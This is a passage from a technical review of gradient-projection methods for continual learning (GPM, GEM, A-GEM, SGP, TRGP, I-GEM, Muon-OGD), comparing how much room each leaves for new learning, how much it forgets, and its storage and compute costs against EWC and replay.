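The results are compatible, and both favour putting the projected gradient into the first average. In the matched test, Ma and colleagues didn't try keeping the original gradient in the second average, so their best method might still improve. The 1/(1 − α) formula can't be used to predict by how much, because they removed the whole conflict instead of a fraction of it.

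The results on late projection are harder to reconcile. Hu and colleagues projected the first average itself, which is close to projecting Adam's finished step, and scored 8.9, slightly better than the 9.1 from projecting each gradient. If late projection were always as harmful as it was for Mistral, that score should have been much worse. The type of constraint may explain the difference. A fixed set of protected directions blocks the same movements throughout training, whereas a constraint on the average old loss blocks one direction that changes from step to step.

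An experiment could settle this by training one model on one sequence of tasks, with the same stored examples throughout. It would test three places to apply the projection (to the gradient used in both of Adam's averages, to the gradient used in the first average only, or to the finished step), each with two constraints (the average old loss or a fixed subspace), and compare the results with replay and a properly tuned EWC. If Adam's second average is limiting the Mistral method, keeping the original gradient in that average should raise the method's strict score above 54.6%. If projecting the finished step fails with the average loss but works with the subspace, the constraint matters more than where the projection is applied. A final set of runs should use plain gradient descent without momentum, where projecting before the optimiser is the same as projecting after it, so any forgetting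 that remains can't come from Adam.

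## How much room projection leaves for new learning, and what it costs

Projection protects old tasks by blocking weight updates in certain directions, which remain unavailable to later tasks. The usual objection is that each new task removes more directions until the network can hardly learn.

To measure how much projection limits new learning, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, tested networks on each new task just after training on it. On split CIFAR-100, networks trained with GPM averaged 71.5% on new tasks, compared with 77.1% for networks trained with replay, which doesn't restrict the direction of weight updates. On split miniImageNet, the averages were 61.6% and 69.5%. GPM still finished slightly ahead of replay on both benchmarks because it forgot less.

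### When a layer fills up

The second layer of the network that Saha and colleagues trained on permuted MNIST has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and therefore 10,000 weights. When GPM protects one input direction, it freezes one combination of weights for each output, or 100 of the layer's 10,000 dimensions. In the run described earlier, this layer's basis was full after six tasks, so each task used about 17 input directions on average, or 1,700 dimensions.

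OGD fills a network far more slowly, because each stored gradient removes only one dimension from the whole network. With 89,000 weights and 200 gradients per task, it could run for about 450 tasks before running out of dimensions. But it protects much less, since each gradient covers only one output on one example.

The number of tasks a layer can hold depends on how many directions each task needs. *The Stable Recovery Manifold* (2026) reports a "recovery subspace" of about eight dimensions in a 512-dimensional representation, and presents this as support for GPM. If each task needed eight new directions, 512 would be enough for 64 tasks. But GPM's bases nearly filled a layer with 512 directions within ten tasks of split CIFAR-100, probably because GPM keeps enough directions to capture nearly all the energy in the old inputs, whether or not the old answers depend on those directions.

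### Projection at a minimum of the old loss

GEM and A-GEM don't store a growing basis, but their inequality constraint can be just as restrictive. Suppose the network starts at θ₀, a strict local minimum of the old loss, where any small change to the weights increases that loss. With exact gradients and vanishingly small steps, one-sided projection never increases the old loss, so the network can't leave θ₀.

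With steps of ordinary size, the network gets one unconstrained step, because the reference gradient is zero at θ₀. Let the old loss be ½‖θ‖² and the new loss ½‖θ − (1, 0)‖². Training starts at (0, 0), and a step size of 0.1 takes the weights to (0.1, 0). There the new gradient is (−0.9, 0) and the reference gradient is (0.1, 0). They point in opposite directions, so the projected gradient is zero and training stops a tenth of the way to the new solution. With a step size of 0.001, it stops a thousandth of the way there. EWC with λ = 1 would reach (0.5, 0), which minimizes the sum of the two losses.

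Real gradients vary from batch to batch, so the network can also move sideways. In this example, a sideways step of length s increases the distance from d to √(d² + s²), which slightly raises the old loss. After 10,000 such steps of length 0.01, the weights have moved a distance of 1. After 100,000 steps of length 0.001, they have moved only 0.32, although the total path is equally long. Smaller steps protect the old task better here only because they keep the network closer to where it started.

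So a network at a minimum of the old loss can learn under this constraint only if the old loss has flat directions, or if the steps are long enough to break the constraint slightly. (If training on the old task stopped early, there is also some slack, which may be part of why GEM does well after a single pass.)

### Spare directions in large networks

The standard argument that projection leaves room for new learning is that large networks have many flat directions. Holding c outputs fixed on each of n old examples imposes nc equations on the weights, so a network with p weights has at least p − nc directions that leave all those outputs unchanged to first order. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights and 10,000 old examples with ten outputs each, that is at least 10.9 million directions.

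The count guarantees less room for language models, because they produce a score for every token in their vocabulary. With 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it guarantees no free directions once the old text is longer than about 220,000 tokens. Many of the equations are surely redundant, though, so the real number of free directions is probably much higher.

*PLATE* (2026) argues that a wide layer contains many neurons whose weights are nearly parallel. It uses this redundancy, instead of old data, to find directions for new learning. This protects old learning only approximately, so the paper's worst-case bound on forgetting doesn't fall to zero.

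Spare directions don't help if the new task needs the protected ones. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the second task has the same labels as the first, but every input x becomes −x. In a single linear layer with weights W, the solution is −W. But the inputs of both tasks span the same subspace, so the new gradient lies entirely inside the protected subspace and projection removes all of it. If the two tasks' inputs were perpendicular, projection would remove nothing. How much projection restricts new learning therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap, as well as on how many directions are left. The restriction is greatest for closely related tasks, where old knowledge should be most useful.

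### Letting protected directions move

Three methods relax GPM's rule that no update may move along a stored direction.

**Scaled gradient projection (SGP)** allows some movement along the less important directions. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, give direction i an importance based on its singular value σ_i:

λ_i = (α + 1)σ_i / (ασ_i + σ_max)

SGP then removes a share λ_i of the gradient along that direction, whereas GPM removes all of it. The strongest direction has an importance of 1, so it stays frozen. A direction with half the largest singular value has an importance of 0.67 if α = 1 and 0.92 if α = 10. As α grows, SGP approaches GPM. Importances add up over tasks, to a maximum of 1, so the network still loses flexibility, but slowly. After 20 tasks, SGP had fully blocked only 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier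 on miniImageNet, and 37% on another 20-task benchmark.

**Trust-region gradient projection (TRGP)** lets a new task use a transformed version of the old weights without changing them. In each layer, it picks the old tasks whose subspaces contain the largest shares of the new gradient, usually the top two. For each one, with basis B, it learns a small matrix Q, and the new task uses WBQBᵀ in place of WBBᵀ, the part of the weights in that subspace. In the example with reversed inputs, Q = −I would solve the new task without changing W.

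TRGP has to store these matrices for every task, and it has to be told which task an image comes from to use the right ones. GPM didn't need that information on permuted MNIST, so the results there (96.3% for TRGP and 93.9% for GPM) aren't directly comparable. Yang and colleagues found that after 20 tasks on miniImageNet the extra matrices held about 50 times as many numbers as the original network, although Lin and colleagues describe their network as having a fixed capacity.

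**Restricted orthogonal gradient projection (ROGO)**, from Yang and colleagues, finds the directions in the protected subspace closest to the new task's gradients and allows updates along them. It also learns a scaling matrix, penalized for moving away from the identity, but merges the result into the weights after each task. This avoids the growing storage, but it changes weights that old tasks use.

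All three papers used the same two benchmarks and took most of their baselines from the GPM paper:

| Method | Split CIFAR-100 | Backward transfer | Split miniImageNet | Training time compared with GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 68.8% | −0.02 | 52.0% | – |
| Replay | 71.7% | −0.06 | 58.9% | – |
| GPM | 72.5% | 0.00 | 60.4% | – |
| ROGO | 74.0% | −0.01 | 63.7% | about 50% more |
| TRGP | 74.5% | −0.01 | 61.8% | up to 78% more |
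| SGP | 76.1% | −0.01 | 62.8% | up to 17% more |
| Joint training | 79.6% | – | 69.5% | – |

The relaxed methods lost about one percentage point of backward transfer on CIFAR-100 but gained 1.6 to 3.6 points of final accuracy. SGP closed half the gap between GPM and joint training on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on each new task was about five points higher than GPM's there and about four points higher on miniImageNet, and it used only 0.1% more memory.

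Giving new tasks too much freedom cancels the gain. At the loosest threshold Yang and colleagues tried, ROGO's backward transfer on CIFAR-100 fell to −0.03 and its accuracy to 72.0%, slightly below GPM. Removing the penalty on the scaling matrix had a similar effect. Each of these methods therefore needs tuning, as EWC does. For example, the best α for SGP was 10 on CIFAR-100 and 1 on miniImageNet.

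Saha and Roy also trained an agent on six Atari games in sequence, where SGP accumulated 12% more reward than GPM. With both methods, the agent forgot catastrophically when Adam received projected gradients, so they projected Adam's output instead. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that Adam can undo a projection applied before it.

### A soft constraint that is stricter than A-GEM

*Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* sounds like another relaxation, but it tightens A-GEM. It scales both gradients to length one, giving ĝ and ĝ_ref, and requires an inner product of at least ε instead of zero. When the gradients conflict, the update is:

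g̃ = ĝ − (⟨ĝ, ĝ_ref⟩ − ε) ĝ_ref

The corrected gradient's inner product with ĝ_ref is exactly ε, so the old loss falls to first order instead of staying constant. Like GEM's margin, this adds some replay to every correction.

The stricter rule hardly hurt new learning. On permuted MNIST, accuracy on the last task fell from 96.0% with A-GEM to 95.1%, while accuracy on the first task rose from 84.6% to 87.2%. Average accuracy rose from 89.8% to 91.3%, compared with 90.6% for plain replay and 67.6% for EWC. On split CIFAR-100, the average rose from 58.6% to 63.9%. Running time and memory use were nearly the same as A-GEM's.

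Some of the gain may come from a change in the size of the corrected steps, because the method scales the gradients to length one and A-GEM doesn't. Some may also come from the choice of ε, which was tuned through repeated searches for the best final average accuracy, the same measure the paper reports.

### Storage and extra passes in large models

These methods need a lot of memory and computation when a model has billions of weights. At two bytes per number, one gradient for a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing 200 OGD gradients per task would take up 2.8 terabytes per task. Singh and colleagues note that the number of operations per update grows in the same way, because OGD compares each new gradient with every stored one.

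GPM stores at most n² numbers for a layer with n inputs, so its storage relative to the weights depends on the layer's shape. For the small MNIST network, this maximum is 0.63 million numbers, about seven times the number of weights, because most of them belong to the first layer, which has 784 inputs and only 100 outputs. For a language-model layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full basis is as large as the weight matrix. Finding the basis also takes computation. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) identifies activation storage and repeated singular value decompositions as the main overheads in large vision-language models, and offers a faster way to construct the free subspace.

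Methods that store examples avoid these large bases, but at each update A-GEM needs one extra pass through the model and GEM needs one per old task.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this overhead by training only a small correction BA to each frozen weight matrix W, where B has r columns and A has r rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

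Gradients, bases and importance estimates are smaller when they cover only the adapter. *Beyond Retention* (2026) says the matrices that define protected subspaces are infeasible to compute and store for full foundation models, and instead estimates the subspace inside LoRA from a small set of examples.

### GEM's constraints inside LoRA

In January 2026, Tekmen and colleagues published I-GEM, which applies GEM's constraints only to the LoRA weights. They wanted to fix two problems with GEM in large models: the size of its gradients, and a quadratic program that the original code solves on the CPU while the rest of training runs on the GPU.

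I-GEM keeps everything on the GPU and solves the dual problem only approximately. If the rows of G are the old adapter gradients and v holds the multipliers, it repeats this step a few times:

v ← max(0, v − η_v(GGᵀv + Gg))

It then uses g̃ = g + Gᵀv. It starts the multipliers from their values at the previous update, which saves iterations because they usually change little in between.

In the earlier example, g = (3, 1), the one old gradient is (−1, 1), and the exact multiplier is 1. Starting from zero with η_v = 0.4, I-GEM's multiplier goes to 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, so three iterations remove 99.2% of the conflict.

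The researchers tested I-GEM on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, using three news-classification tasks that differed in their mix of topics:

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Time per projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 77.5% ± 3.3 | 0.10 | 1.96 s |
| A-GEM | 76.0% ± 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.0002 s |
| I-GEM | 77.4% ± 3.3 | 0.11 | 0.0022 s |

I-GEM projects about 900 times as fast as GEM with nearly the same accuracy. The paper calls it "decisively more accurate" than A-GEM, but the 1.4-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment doesn't show that any of these constraints reduced forgetting, because the comparison didn't include EWC, replay or unprotected training.

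The timings cover only the projection. I-GEM still needs a gradient for each old task, and with many tasks those extra passes would probably take most of its running time. With at most two old tasks here, GEM's program had at most two variables, so most of its two seconds was probably overhead.

### Muon-OGD: projection for a different optimiser

*Muon-OGD* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the poor fit between ordinary projection and Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices. Ordinary projection treats a matrix as a long list of numbers and measures its Euclidean length. Muon instead limits the spectral norm of an update, the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition G = UΣVᵀ, Muon uses UVᵀ, which gives every direction in the update the same strength.

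Muon can undo a projection. Suppose the protected direction is the matrix C = diag(1, −3), with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The gradient G = diag(3, 1) is already perpendicular to C, since 3 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = 0. Muon turns G into diag(1, 1), whose inner product with C is −2, so the update has a component along the protected direction.

Muon-OGD, published in May 2026, puts both requirements into one problem. For an update Δ, with ‖Δ‖₂ as its spectral norm:

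minimise ⟨G, Δ⟩ subject to ‖Δ‖₂ ≤ η and ⟨C_i, Δ⟩ = 0 for every protected direction C_i

In the example, the solution is −η × diag(1, 1/3), which satisfies the constraint while using Muon's full step size in the first entry. The general problem has no closed-form solution, so the method adjusts the multipliers step by step. Let the columns of P and Q be the k strongest left and right singular vectors from the pretrained model or task, and let Λ be a k × k matrix of multipliers. Each update goes like this:

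1. Combine the new gradient with earlier ones to get G.
2. Form H = G + PΛQᵀ.
3. Approximate Muon's version of H, called S, with a few matrix multiplications.
4. Subtract a small multiple of PᵀSQ from Λ, to counteract any movement that remains in the protected directions. One or two rounds of steps 2 to 4 are enough.
5. Recompute S with the final Λ and move the weights by −ηS.

This constraint blocks far fewer dimensions than GPM's, leaving more room for new learning. With k = 32 and a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it blocks 32² = 1,024 dimensions, while GPM would block 131,072 to protect 32 input directions. P and Q together hold only 1.6% as many numbers as the matrix. However, the layer's outputs on old inputs can still change in any direction outside P.

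Lu and colleagues tested the method on T5-Large and on seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, as well as Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the baselines also use orthogonal directions. O-LoRA gives each task its own low-rank adapter and keeps the adapters perpendicular, while OSFT fine-tunes the full model away from its dominant singular directions. Here is the average final accuracy:

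| Method | T5-Large, short sequences | T5-Large, 15 tasks | Llama 2 7B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.5% | 7.4% | 23.0% |
| EWC | 50.3% | 45.1% | – |
| Replay | 57.8% | 54.2% | – |
| O-LoRA | 75.8% | 69.6% | 41.3% |
| OSFT | 75.9% | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Muon-OGD | 78.9% | 72.0% | 49.4% |
| Joint training | 80.0% | 76.5% | 52.3% |

On TRACE, a sequence of eight varied tasks including coding and arithmetic, Muon-OGD's backward transfer was −4.7 points, compared with −7.1 for OSFT and −6.2 for O-LoRA.

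Among the methods in the table that learn the tasks in sequence, Muon-OGD has the best average in every column, but its lead over OSFT on the 15-task sequences is small compared with the effect of tuning its multiplier step size. For one order of those tasks, accuracy was 72.2% with the chosen step size, 67.3% with a third of it and 66.5% with five-thirds of it. The model also still forgot a lot in that order, with accuracy on MNLI, the first task, falling from 84.9% to 47.2%.

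I'm not convinced that the new projection explains the whole gain, because Muon itself may learn better than the optimisers it replaced. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on coding, then mathematics, then medicine, Muon-OGD was already three points ahead of unprotected fine-tuning after coding, when there was no earlier task in the sequence to forget. Running Muon without the constraints would separate the two effects.

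Replay's low scores are also surprising because it preserved nearly all of Mistral's old answers in Ma and colleagues' experiments. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the setup.

### When EWC or replay is cheaper

The table gives rough costs for fully fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per number. It assumes 10,000 stored texts of 2 kilobytes each and ten old tasks:

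| Method | Storage for old tasks | Extra memory for old gradients | Extra work per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 28 GB | – | Adding the penalty |
| Replay | 20 MB | – | One pass over old examples |
| A-GEM | 20 MB | 14 GB | One pass, then the projection |
| GEM | 20 MB | 140 GB | Ten passes, then the dual program |
| OGD | 28 TB | – | Comparison with 2,000 gradients |

If the user may keep old examples, replay needs by far the least storage. With the same examples and batch size, A-GEM can't use less compute or memory than replay, because it needs the same pass over those examples and must also store a separate reference gradient. The extra memory is worthwhile only if projection gives better results.

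EWC needs less computation than replay because it makes no passes over old data while learning a new task. The table's figure of 28 gigabytes for EWC is for a single running penalty. Using LoRA at r = 8 would reduce this to about 0.1 gigabytes and GEM's 140 gigabytes to about 0.5, though GEM would still need its ten passes.

Projection with stored bases is most worthwhile when the old data is gone and training on each new task is long. Like EWC, GPM needs no further passes over old data, and for a square layer its full basis takes half the space of EWC's two numbers per weight. For a layer with many more inputs than outputs, EWC takes less space. Muon-OGD's constraints need far less storage than either, but they add matrix multiplications to every update.
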